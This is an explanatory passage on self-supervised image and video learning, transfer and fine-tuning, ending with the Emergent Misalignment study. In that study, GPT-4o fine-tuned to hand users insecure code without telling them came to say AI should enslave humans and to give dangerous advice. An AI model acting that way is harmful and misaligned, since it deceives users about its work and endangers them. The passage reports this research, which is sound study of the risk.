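Suppose the matching view has a similarity of 0.9, three other views have similarities of 0.1 each, and the temperature τ is 0.5. The matching view contributes exp(1.8) = 6.05, and each of the others contributes exp(0.2) = 1.22. The probability of the correct match is 6.05 / (6.05 + 3 × 1.22) = 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. This is the same calculation as for the next token, with the other pictures in the batch taking the place of the vocabulary. The correction makes the matching views more similar to each other and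 less similar to the rest. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give a probability of 0.999 and almost no correction, so a low temperature concentrates training on the pairs that are hard to tell apart. Real batches are much larger, and in a batch of 8,192 photographs, each matching pair is compared with 16,382 other views.

The choice of distortions determines what the model learns. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colours alone can distinguish photographs. A model trained only on crops could therefore match views almost perfectly without learning anything about shapes. Distorting the colours prevents this. When Chen and colleagues increased the colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a network trained on labels fell from 77.0%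 to 75.7%.

One way developers add human knowledge without labels is by choosing how to distort the training images. Distorting colour, for example, trains the model to treat a red car and a blue car as the same kind of thing. That suits ImageNet, whose categories are mostly kinds of object, but it would work poorly for judging whether tomatoes are ripe, which depends on colour.

Chen and colleagues' best model learned to represent images without labels. A simple classifier trained with labels on top of those representations reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the standard ResNet-50 image network trained on all the labels.

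### Captions as the other view

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies a contrastive loss to photographs and their captions. One encoder processes the image and another the text, and they are trained to match each photograph to its own caption among all those in the batch. The trained model can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples. For instance, a user writes "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a stork", and the model picks the description closer to the image.

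Developers can collect captions from the web without paying annotators, but each caption is still a person's description of the picture, so researchers call training on them weakly supervised. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that two recent successors of CLIP, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, were trained on more than 40 billion pairs of images and text. Captions usually name what is in a picture but not where each thing is or how far away, so they give a model little help in learning position or distance.

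### Self-distillation and collapse

Contrastive learning needs to compare each photograph with many others, and it pushes apart the representations of any two photographs in a batch, even if both show spaniels. BYOL (2020) and DINO (2021) avoid these comparisons. They give different views of the same photograph to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's output. In DINO, the student may receive only a small crop, such as a dog's ear, while the teacher receives most of the dog.

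Both networks could output the same list of numbers for every picture. The student would then match the teacher perfectly, with a loss of zero, but the representation would be useless. A contrastive loss discourages this failure, which is called collapse. If all four views in the earlier example had a similarity of 1, the probability of the correct match would be 0.25 and the loss would rise from 0.47 to 1.39.

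BYOL avoids collapse by treating the two networks differently. The training program corrects only the student, which has a small additional network for predicting the teacher's output. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

θ_teacher ← *m* · θ_teacher + (1 − *m*) · θ_student

With *m* at 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. This does not rule out collapse, because a constant output would still have zero loss, but collapse is rare in practice.

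DINO also controls the networks' outputs to keep training from collapsing. Both networks assign each view probabilities across many unnamed categories. Training could collapse by putting every picture in one category or by spreading every picture evenly across all of them. DINO prevents the first by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores, and the second by sharpening the teacher's probabilities so that a few categories stand out. DINOv3 replaces the running average with a procedure that gives the categories roughly equal shares of each batch. Equal shares make most sense when the training pictures are varied and balanced, which is one reason to select them carefully.

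### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2021, adapt BERT's fill-in-the-gap training to images. A typical setup cuts each image into 196 patches and hides 147 of them. An encoder processes the 49 visible patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. After training, developers discard the decoder.

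The program hides far more of its input than the 15% that BERT hides, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a model could fill a small hole by continuing the surrounding colours. To complete a bicycle from a quarter of its patches, the model must have learned something about bicycles. Collapse is not a problem, because the true pixels are a fixed target that differs from picture to picture. Designers also don't need to decide whether colour matters.

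A drawback of masked autoencoders is that they still have to predict pixels, including unpredictable detail. Siméoni and colleagues describe them as good starting points for fine-tuning, but say that later methods, which predict learned representations instead, produce more powerful, higher-level features.

### Predicting representations

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in a position paper titled *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It combines the hidden patches of a masked autoencoder with a learned target, as in self-distillation. Assran and colleagues used it for V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model. A program removes patches from a video clip *y* to make a masked clip *x*. The encoder *E* processes *x*, and a predictor *P* estimates the representation of each missing patch from the result and the patch's position Δ. A teacher encoder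 *Ē*, whose weights slowly follow those of *E*, processes the whole clip to supply the targets. The loss, counted only on the missing patches, is

‖ *P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*)) ‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. The letters sg stand for stop-gradient, which means the training program makes no corrections through the teacher. This helps prevent collapse.

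Because the target is a representation, the encoder can leave out whatever it cannot predict. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies V-JEPA to recordings of surgery, gives glare and smoke as examples. The model can then represent how the instruments and organs are arranged and move. The method also needs no hand-chosen colour distortions, as *VJEPA* (2026) notes for I-JEPA, the first image version. A person still decides which patches to hide.

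The drawback is that the loss is hard to interpret, because the targets change as the teacher changes. *OmniRAS* warns that the loss can fall without the representations becoming more useful, so developers have to check progress on outside tasks. A language model's loss on a fixed text is also an imperfect measure of intelligence, but its target stays the same.

There is fairly good evidence that representations are a better training target than pixels, though few comparisons vary only the target. On Something-Something v2, which tests whether models can identify actions such as pushing an object or pretending to push it, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3% with about a billion weights. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder of similar size, scored 56.1%, but the two models had different training data and may have had different classifiers on top. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study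 which found that video models' internal representations were informative about actions more because of prediction than reconstruction.

In *LeJEPA* (2025), LeCun and Randall Balestriero tried to replace the teacher and the stop-gradient with a single mathematical condition. Their method projects the representations in a batch onto random directions and adds a penalty if the resulting numbers depart from a bell curve. A collapsed model puts every image at the same point, so its numbers look nothing like a bell curve and the penalty is large. Two models trained on ImageNet's pictures without their labels reached 77.1% and 78.5% accuracy with simple classifiers. They also did better than I-JEPA on other image collections, although they were no larger and trained for less time. Their ImageNet accuracy is only slightly above the 76.5% that SimCLR reached five years earlier with a different network.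 LeJEPA mainly makes training simpler and more stable, including in a test with 1.8 billion weights.

In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, extended this approach to a model that predicts the effects of actions. They trained it directly from pixels with just a prediction loss and a bell-curve penalty. The model has 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor and plans up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models. Its prediction errors are also larger for physically implausible events. These results come from fairly simple control tasks. Maes and colleagues describe earlier JEPA methods as fragile.

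### DINOv3 against labels and captions

DINOv3, from Meta, is the clearest test so far of how good an image model can become without labels or captions. It has 6.7 billion weights and combines DINO's loss on whole pictures with a loss on masked patches. Siméoni and colleagues froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier or predictor to its representations for each task. ImageNet and ObjectNet test whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and ObjectNet's photographs are deliberately difficult. ADE20k tests whether it can assign each part of a scene to a category such as wall or tree, and is scored by how much the predicted areas overlap the true ones. NYUv2 tests how well it can estimate distances.

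| Model | Supplied with the training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ADE20k overlap | NYUv2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Nothing | 88.4% | 79.0% | 55.9% | 0.309 m |
| DINOv2 | Nothing | 87.3% | 66.4% | 49.5% | 0.372 m |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 38.9% | 0.590 m |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 42.7% | 0.494 m |
| ViT-22B (slightly different test procedure) | Labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | – | – |

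DINOv3 comes within about a point of the two caption-trained models at naming objects on ImageNet and is far ahead at locating things and judging distance. This is consistent with captions leaving out where things are and how far away they are. DINOv3 is also several times larger than the caption-trained models, but size alone does not explain its lead. Web-DINO, another model trained without labels, has 7 billion weights but scores only 42.7% on ADE20k, which tests how well a model locates things in an image.

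Siméoni and colleagues write that DINOv3 learns purely from images. Its loss uses no labels, but people strongly influenced which images it received. The team started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group similar pictures and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion. They then added pictures that resembled those in chosen reference collections, and some existing collections outright. One training batch in ten contained only pictures from ImageNet, which researchers had gathered to fit a list of named categories.

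A shorter experiment measured the effect of this selection. Training on the final mixture instead of the raw pool raised ImageNet accuracy only from 84.8% to 87.2%, but it raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%, and the score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.9. So DINOv3's breadth depends a great deal on people choosing training data that covers many fields.

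With longer training, the model kept getting better at naming objects, but after about 200,000 steps it became worse at marking out regions because unrelated patches of an image came to have similar representations. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with Gram anchoring, which penalises the model when the similarity between any two patches departs from what it was in an earlier version of the model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects depend on the model's size and on which earlier version serves as the reference. *CODI* (2026) presents another remedy, which may work better in small models. It improved the overlap score by 1.2 points over Gram anchoring when fine-tuning the same model, and by 2.9 when training from scratch.

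### V-JEPA 2 and robot planning

Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They filtered the largest source, YouTube, by keeping scenes that resembled the training clips of four standard video collections, which they also used to test the model. They kept the test videos themselves out. In a trial with a smaller model, the filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. As with DINOv3, people decided in advance which kinds of scene mattered.

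V-JEPA 2 did well at recognising and anticipating movement. Given a cooking video that stopped one second before the next action, it had the right action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its lead over image models at recognising motion is less certain. On Something-Something v2, Assran and colleagues measured 75.3% for V-JEPA 2 and 49.9% for SigLIP 2, an image model. In a similar comparison, Siméoni and colleagues later measured 73.8% for V-JEPA 2 and 68.8% for SigLIP 2. The gap shrank from 25 points to five, apparently because the two teams adapted the image model to video differently.

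To control a robot, a model must also predict what each action will do. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They used the arm's recorded positions and calculated its movements from them, but they did not use task descriptions or any record of whether an attempt had succeeded. The predictor learned to estimate the next frame's representation from the earlier frames, positions and movements.

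The finished system plans by comparing predicted outcomes with a picture of the goal. It samples 800 random movements, predicts the representation that would follow each, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal. It then samples new movements around the best ones, repeats this for ten rounds, carries out one movement and plans again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds.

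Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a system pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then fine-tuned on the same collection of robot video, placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. Cosmos, which plans by generating video, needed four minutes per movement and never placed either object, though it considered only a tenth as many movements in each round.

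The tasks were easier than they sound. For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Ten trials are also too few to measure success rates precisely. The arm succeeded more often at placing the cup than at just grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp.

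V-JEPA 2's result is still impressive for so little robot data, but it is less clear how much of it is due to transfer from internet video. Measuring that would require training the same predictor on an encoder without the video pretraining. Comparisons with Octo and Cosmos don't isolate the effect, because those models differ from V-JEPA 2 in many other ways.

V-JEPA 2.1, released in 2026, is designed to represent each part of a scene more precisely. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 adds a loss on the visible patches, with targets from several layers of the teacher network.

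### LeCun's case for learning from sensory data

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will develop and what an action would change. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his view that large language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet Leiphone reported on a conference talk (*Yann LeCun 万字演讲*) in which he also dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem. He proposes predicting representations instead.

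The Financial Express article *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* sets out more of his reasoning. A cat can judge the path of a jumping mouse without having read any text. A teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because they already know from years of experience what happens when a car hits a wall. People rarely write down what every reader already knows, so a model trained on text may never learn it well. A system that can predict the consequences of its actions could also plan for situations absent from its training data.

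LeCun adds that language models are unreliable because they write one token at a time and their errors accumulate. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining an answer, a 1,000-token answer would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such error. This is the weakest part of his case, because the calculation assumes that no mistake can be undone, whereas a reasoning model can check its work and correct it. World models also accumulate errors, which Assran and colleagues list among the reasons their own system cannot plan far ahead.

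The main reply to LeCun is the progress of language models. Pachocki says OpenAI's recent models have solved open mathematical problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting tokens is a dead end. But solving these problems does not show that the models understand the physical world. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had trouble counting objects in a picture, which is the kind of weakness one would expect if LeCun is right.

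Many leading models are no longer trained on text alone, however, and developers can combine language models with sensory learning. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and trained the pair to answer questions about videos. The combined model scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a test of physical and visual understanding, and set records for systems of its size on several tests. Even if LeCun is right that sensory learning is necessary, language models may therefore still be a suitable foundation.

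How much this matters for predictions about AI depends on the work involved. Programming and mathematics are done in symbols, so a system might speed up AI research without learning to handle physical objects. To outperform people in nearly every field, it would also have to be better at surgery and plumbing, where there is little evidence so far for either approach. A more direct test of LeCun's claim would be to train two otherwise identical language models, one of them also on video, and compare their answers to written questions about physical situations absent from both models' training data.

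## Adapting a pretrained model to a new task

Developers adapt a pretrained model by training some or all of its weights on data for the new task. They usually compare it with a model of the same design trained from scratch, starting from random weights and using only the new data. For images, pretraining has often helped less than researchers expected. It helps most when there is little new data and the new task resembles the old one, and it sometimes makes performance worse.

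### Three ways to adapt a model

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, write a network as two parts:

*f*(*x*) = γ · φ(*x*; θ)

The layers φ, with weights θ, turn an input *x* into a representation. A final layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight in γ and adds up the results.

To fit a linear probe, researchers freeze θ and train only γ. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers the model already produces, so its accuracy indicates how much relevant information the representation holds in a simple form. The simple classifier that Chen and colleagues fitted to SimCLR's representations was a linear probe.

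Full fine-tuning updates θ as well, starting from the pretrained values. The model can then learn features it lacked, so the result depends on how good a starting point the pretrained weights are. With little data, a model with so many adjustable weights may overfit, meaning it fits accidental patterns in the training examples and does worse on new ones.

Low-rank fine-tuning, usually under the name LoRA, is a compromise. It leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

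*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*

where *s* is a constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A developer can keep one copy of the large model and a small correction for each task.

### How the test changes the ranking

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised image models and one model trained on labels across 40 tasks. All 14 used the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. For 11 labelled image datasets, Ericsson and colleagues fitted linear probes and also fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives average scores for five of the models, with their ranks among all 14.

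| Model | Linear probe | Rank | Full fine-tuning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 78.9% | 1 | 85.6% | 1 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 75.1% | 4 | 80.5% | 8 |
| Trained on labels | 73.8% | 5 | 84.6% | 4 |
| SeLa-v2 | 72.1% | 9 | 84.9% | 3 |
| PCL-v1 | 56.7% | 14 | 79.9% | 9 |

A developer who relied on the probe would choose SimCLR-v2 over SeLa-v2 and end up with a model that scores four points lower after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shrinks the differences between models. PCL-v1 trails the best model by 22 points with a probe but by six after fine-tuning, apparently because much of what its representations lacked was easy to learn from the new data.

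The amount of target data matters too. When Ericsson and colleagues trained a linear probe on the full training set, it identified car models correctly 44.9% of the time using the model pretrained on labels and 58.6% using DeepCluster-v2. They also ran an easier test with five kinds of car and 20 examples of each, assigning each new picture to the kind whose average representation was nearest. In that test, the model pretrained on labels did better, with 82.7% accuracy against 69.5% for DeepCluster-v2.

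Accuracy on ImageNet predicted performance well on similar photographs, less well on locating objects or estimating the angle of surfaces, and hardly at all on some unfamiliar kinds of picture. SwAV beat MoCo-v1 on ImageNet by 75.3% to 60.6%, but MoCo-v1 beat SwAV by 53.8% to 47.1% on a five-way test with pictures of skin lesions.

Ericsson and colleagues concluded that no method was best overall. Image models have improved greatly since then, but *GRAFT* (2026) still describes the leading ones as having complementary strengths and proposes merging several into one encoder.

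### Which layers carry over

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested layer by layer whether a network's features transfer to a new task. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added untrained layers on top and trained those on B. If the hybrid performed as well as the network trained entirely on B, the copied layers were general enough for both tasks.

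Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers, which detect simple features such as edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell as they copied more layers, and with seven it was 8 percentage points lower. The drop grew to 25 points in a second experiment, where one half of the data held man-made objects and the other half natural ones. Even then, the copied layers worked better than random ones.

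Some of the drop in accuracy was not caused by the change of task. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network B, froze them and retrained the rest on the same task. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. Without the control, this drop would have looked like evidence that the middle layers were specialised.

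When the copied layers were fine-tuned instead of frozen, the hybrid beat the network trained only on B by an average of 1.6 points. A control fine-tuned for just as long showed almost no gain, so longer training does not explain the improvement.

Yosinski and colleagues measured how well a network's features transfer, but a network may also never learn a feature that a later task needs. Yang and colleagues argue that this is common. Suppose a network can compute two features, with positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest group. If that group is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when the first feature exceeds 0.5" classifies the other three correctly without the second feature. Training tends to discard features that do not reduce the error, so the network may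 keep only the first. Suppose a new task then contains both positive groups but only the negatives at (0, 1). The second feature would be enough to separate them. With only the first, a linear probe has to separate 0 from both 1 and −1, which no single threshold can do, even though all these examples were in the pretraining data.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on real images by training four networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights, for 100,000 steps each, and joining their representations. They compared this combination with one network trained for 450,000 steps.

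| Linear probe on | One network | Four networks joined |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 33.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures of objects | 71.0% | 76.8% |

The four networks had apparently learned different features that were equally useful on ImageNet, and some of these features helped on other tasks. Some of the gain could come from the probe having four times as many inputs, but Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single network with as many weights as the four scored 37.3% on species, against 46.6% for the combination. Their claim that greater scale cannot solve the problem goes beyond this evidence. The new experiments cover only pretraining on labels, and the argument extends to full fine-tuning only if the weights barely move from their pretrained values.

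### Faster learning or better results?

A short training run can make pretraining look more useful than it is. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained a ResNet-50 detector, a program that finds the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each. They used 118,000 photographs from the COCO collection and started from either weights pretrained on ImageNet or random weights. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and outlining objects correctly. After 180,000 steps, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they scored 41.1 and 41.3 respectively.

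Pretraining had therefore saved time without improving the final result, and the saving disappears if one counts the work of pretraining itself. With fewer photographs of the new task, the picture changes:

| COCO photographs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 photographs, the network trained from scratch fitted its training examples just as well but did badly on new ones. Adjusting its settings raised the score only to 5.4.

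Yosinski and colleagues found a lasting gain from pretraining on a large target dataset, while He and colleagues found none. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the earlier experiments, both the source and target tasks were to name what a picture shows. He and colleagues' detectors also had to draw boxes around objects, which requires knowing exactly where they are, and ImageNet's labels do not specify this. The detectors trained from scratch did about a point better than the pretrained ones on a stricter score that counts only accurately placed boxes.

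Training from scratch still outperforms pretraining in some fields. Yang and colleagues report a 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues on a varied set of DNA tasks. Networks with about 10 million weights, designed for each task and trained from scratch, averaged 0.761. The best pretrained genetic model scored 0.725, and another with 2.5 billion weights scored 0.697. Xu and colleagues searched for a suitable design for each task, so part of the task-specific networks' advantage may come from the search.

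### Medical images and the match between tasks

Transfer is appealing in medicine because expert labels are expensive. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested the standard practice of starting from ImageNet weights. One task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The measure was the chance that a model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. ImageNet pretraining raised this from 96.4% to 96.7% for ResNet-50 and made no difference to a network one-twentieth of the size, which stayed at 95.8%. Results on chest X-rays were mixed.

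These tests used around 200,000 images. With only 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller network reached 93.6% from scratch. So some of the benefit came from compensating for a network that was too large for the task. Raghu and colleagues also compared the networks' representations before and after fine-tuning, and found meaningful reuse of pretrained features only in the lowest couple of layers. Copying only the typical size of the pretrained weights, without the features, still made training much faster.

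Retinal disease shows up as small local marks, such as red dots, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject. Pretraining on images closer to the target task seems to help. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) reports that RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal images, transferred well to several eye tasks, including grading diabetic disease. The paper also notes that researchers have paid less attention to how the choice of pretraining task affects transfer.

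Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, examined that choice with two models pretrained on prostate scans. ProFound learned by reconstructing hidden parts of scans, and ProViCNet learned by contrastive training guided by marked lesions. The table gives the computing time for fine-tuning each model as a share of the time for training the same design from scratch.

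| Task | ProFound | ProViCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting distorted scans | 31% | 50% |
| Sharpening scans | 42% | 54% |
| Converting one type of scan into another | 45% | 43% |
| Outlining lesions | 50% | 39% |
| Grading the suspicion of cancer | 72% | 45% |

The model trained on reconstruction saved the most time on repairing images, and the model trained with lesion marks saved the most on finding lesions. ProFound's grading accuracy was also nearly the same with pretraining (0.634) as without it (0.620). Both models were pretrained on images of the right organ from the right type of scanner, so closely matched images are not enough if the pretraining task teaches the wrong features.

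Huang and colleagues also claim that accuracy gains track how closely tasks match, which they measure by how much a model's representations change during fine-tuning. The evidence is weak. They tested only five tasks per model and report identical gains for both models on two of them, probably by mistake. They also write that they froze ProFound's encoder, in which case its representations could not have changed. And because researchers can compute the measure only after fine-tuning, they cannot use it to predict which tasks will benefit.

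### Effective data transferred

Accuracy scores from different tasks are hard to compare, so Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. At OpenAI, they pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on programs in the Python language and recorded the loss. They then worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss from scratch. The effective data transferred, *D*_T, is this amount minus the Python used in fine-tuning, *D*_F. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a power law:

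*D*_T = 19,000 · *D*_F^0.18 · *N*^0.38

where *N* is the number of weights and both amounts of data are in characters.

For a model with a billion weights and a million characters of Python, roughly the length of a few novels, the law gives a *D*_T of about 600 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth 600 times as much Python as the developer had. With ten million characters of Python, *D*_T rises only to about 910 million, or 91 times the amount available. A model ten times as large would transfer 2.4 times as much. The law is approximate, however. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it predicts that pretraining is worth 475 times the available data, while Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times from their measurements.

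Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. This raised the constant to 210,000 and lowered the exponent on *D*_F to 0.096, which in the same case gives 2.1 billion characters, 3.5 times as much as pretraining on text alone. The exponent on model size stayed at 0.38. They suggest that the exponent on *D*_F could measure how close a source is to a target, with lower values for closer pairs. Such a measure would be a step towards the scale of near and far transfer that the field lacks. But they tested only one target, Python, and Python programs contain much English in their comments and names.

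The English pretraining text might also have contained some Python. Before fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. If stray Python explained this, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. Instead, the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5, so Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the effect was genuine transfer.

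Their law does not include the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that does:

*L* = (*G* + *A* · *p*^−*a*) · *f*^−*b* + *E*

where *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters on the right are constants to estimate for each pair of tasks. More pretraining shrinks the term with *A* but never touches *G*. A large *G* therefore means that developers cannot replace data for the target with more data from the source, however much they collect.

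In the 2024 formula, a given amount of pretraining multiplies the value of the fine-tuning data by a constant factor, while in the earlier law that factor falls as fine-tuning data grows. Hernandez and colleagues' fit also broke down once the fine-tuning data exceeded about a tenth of the Python that a model could use. Neither formula is safe to extrapolate far beyond the measured range.

### A bound on target error

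Theorists have tried to guarantee how well a classifier will do on new data without measuring it. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. If a classifier *h* has an error rate ε_S on the source, its error on the target is at most

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + *D* + λ

The divergence *D* compares how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and takes the largest difference for any pair in the family under consideration. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

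Suppose a hospital wants to use the university's spam filter, which has an error rate of 5% on university mail. Suppose also that the divergence is 10% and that some ideal filter is wrong on 1% of the mail in each place, so the joint error is 2%. The university's filter and the ideal filter can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 6% of university mail. On hospital mail they can disagree on at most 10 percentage points more, or 16%. The ideal filter is wrong on 1% of hospital mail, so the university's filter is wrong on at most 17%.

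The bound shows why similar inputs are not enough. The pharmacist wants the drug circulars that others discard, so no single filter can suit them all. λ is therefore large, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

For large models, *D* is the main problem. A network with billions of weights can represent so many classifiers that two of them may well agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. *D* is then 100%, and the bound allows an error of 107%. The true error could still be 5%, because training does not pick a classifier at random from all those the network can represent. The bound also assumes one classification task and two known distributions of inputs. A chatbot writes open-ended text and its users keep finding new tasks for it, so there is often no single error rate to bound.

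### Negative transfer and forgetting

Pretraining can leave a model worse off than training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, these models did better without pretraining on English. The pretrained ones did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size can usefully absorb. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if the weights had hardened and could no longer adapt. They tuned the training settings very little and did not test whether large models behave the same way.

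A pretrained model may also have learned a shortcut. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which Kirichenko and colleagues pretrained a network on pictures of an object beside a handwritten digit. The network had to identify the object, but the digit matched the correct answer 99% of the time. The researchers then fitted a linear probe on balanced data, where the digit was no help. The probe reached 81% accuracy on one set of pictures, compared with 90% for a network trained directly on balanced data, because the pretrained network had relied on the digit and learned the object less well.

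Training on a new task can also damage what a model could do before, which is called forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on the new data, so nothing prevents those adjustments from making the model worse at something else. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting in Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates both text and images. They used low-rank fine-tuning, with which earlier work had found that models learn less and forget less than with full fine-tuning.

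The model was trained on Welsh text, then anime pictures, then medical text. The table gives its perplexity (lower is better) on Welsh and general English, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| After training on | Welsh perplexity | English perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40.7 | 13.7 | 48.1% |
| Welsh text | 9.6 | 12.2 | 47.7% |
| Then anime pictures | 4,634 | 229.8 | 47.2% |
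| Then medical text | 40.8 | 12.1 | 47.7% |

A single round of training appeared harmless. The second round severely damaged the model's text prediction but barely changed its MMLU score, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. The third round restored the model's English but left its Welsh no better than before the first. In the reverse order, the model retained its ability to predict medical text somewhat better. Its perplexity on that text rose from 8.7 to 13,513 after the pictures, then fell to 10.9 after the Welsh, still better than the original model's 12.8. So some of the collapse was reversible and had not erased what the model had learned.

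Colasurdo and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, which placed no constraint on the model's text while it learned to draw. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's text predictions, the model retained its general English through the picture training, though its Welsh still got worse. Most of these figures come from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a rise from 9.6 to 4,634 is unlikely to be noise.

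Training Janus-Pro on Welsh text also did little to improve the pictures it generated from Welsh prompts, even though the model uses the same core weights for text and pictures. The improvement closed only 3% of the gap between its results on Welsh and English prompts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In other cases, fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour far outside the task it was meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with code that has security flaws, without telling the user. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or the assistant's attitude to people. Afterwards, the model sometimes said in ordinary conversation that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its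 answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Control models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. So the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not just on learning to write flawed code. Training on covertly harmful answers seems to have made the model more likely to produce harmful answers in general.

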